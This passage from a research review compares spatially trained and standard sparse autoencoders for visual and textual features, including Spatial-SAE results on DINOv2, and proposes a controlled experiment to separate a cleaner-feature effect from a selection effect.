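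*SAVERA* (2026) also trains on text. It uses one encoder for visual and textual representations, a separate decoder for each, and objectives that align their activations. A feature can then have the same index in both modalities without sharing a direction, which avoids the compromise that Lee and colleagues describe. But a visual penalty could still change which texts activate a feature, because the encoder is shared.

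### Better controls, but only for images

Mencattini and colleagues made a more carefully controlled comparison, but it does not cover textual features. Their Spatial-SAE divides each patch's features into a smooth part, which it estimates from the neighbouring patches, and a remainder, which a second encoder models. One penalty discourages differences in activation between neighbouring patches in the smooth part, and another encourages contrast between neighbours in the remainder.

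SAEs trained for visual coherence were compared with standard SAEs on DINOv2, using the same dictionary size and sparsity budget. The evaluation used object outlines drawn by people that were not used in training. For each type of object, the F1 score of the feature that detected it best was expressed as a percentage of a trained classifier's F1 score. With a Top-K SAE, this percentage rose from 57.5 to 65.4, averaged over five seeds. A separate measure of how well features followed object boundaries rose from 15.5 to 25.9.

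So spatial training can improve visual features even when they are no sparser and the test isn't built from the regions used in training. This makes the visual half of the claim by Liao and colleagues more credible. But reconstruction was also clearly less accurate. The fraction of variance explained was higher for the standard SAE, by 0.11 for broad patterns across the image and 0.37 for fine ones.

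Fine patterns include edges and small objects. Captions often name small objects, so a similar loss in a shared dictionary could weaken features with clear textual meanings. This experiment can't test that because DINOv2 has no text input. On simulated data, the spatial method also reconstructed less accurately with three of the four types of SAE, but more accurately with the fourth.

### Comparing each feature with itself

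A direct test of the two explanations would follow the same features before and after visual training. Retraining from scratch makes this difficult because it produces a new set of features. Yao and colleagues instead train a standard SAE first and add the visual and cross-modal objectives in a second stage. They did this to keep training stable, since starting from scratch with strong phrase matching left 3,371 of the 8,192 features dead. It would also make a fair comparison possible:

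1. Train one standard dictionary on images, captions and ordinary text.
2. Make two copies and train both for the same number of further steps, adding the region penalties to only one.
3. Lower the number of active features in the other copy until the two match, on patches and on text tokens separately.
4. Write textual labels from texts alone and test them on texts that the explainer has not seen.
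5. Compare each feature with its counterpart in the other copy, leaving out pairs whose directions have moved far apart but still counting their labels in the totals.

Some features have a textual label in both copies. If their texts are more coherent in the penalised copy, the visual penalties have made these features cleaner. If their scores are the same and the average rises only because other features have lost their labels, the rise is a selection effect. Comparing the total number of passing textual labels in each copy, averaged over several starting dictionaries, would show whether the visual training harmed the textual features.
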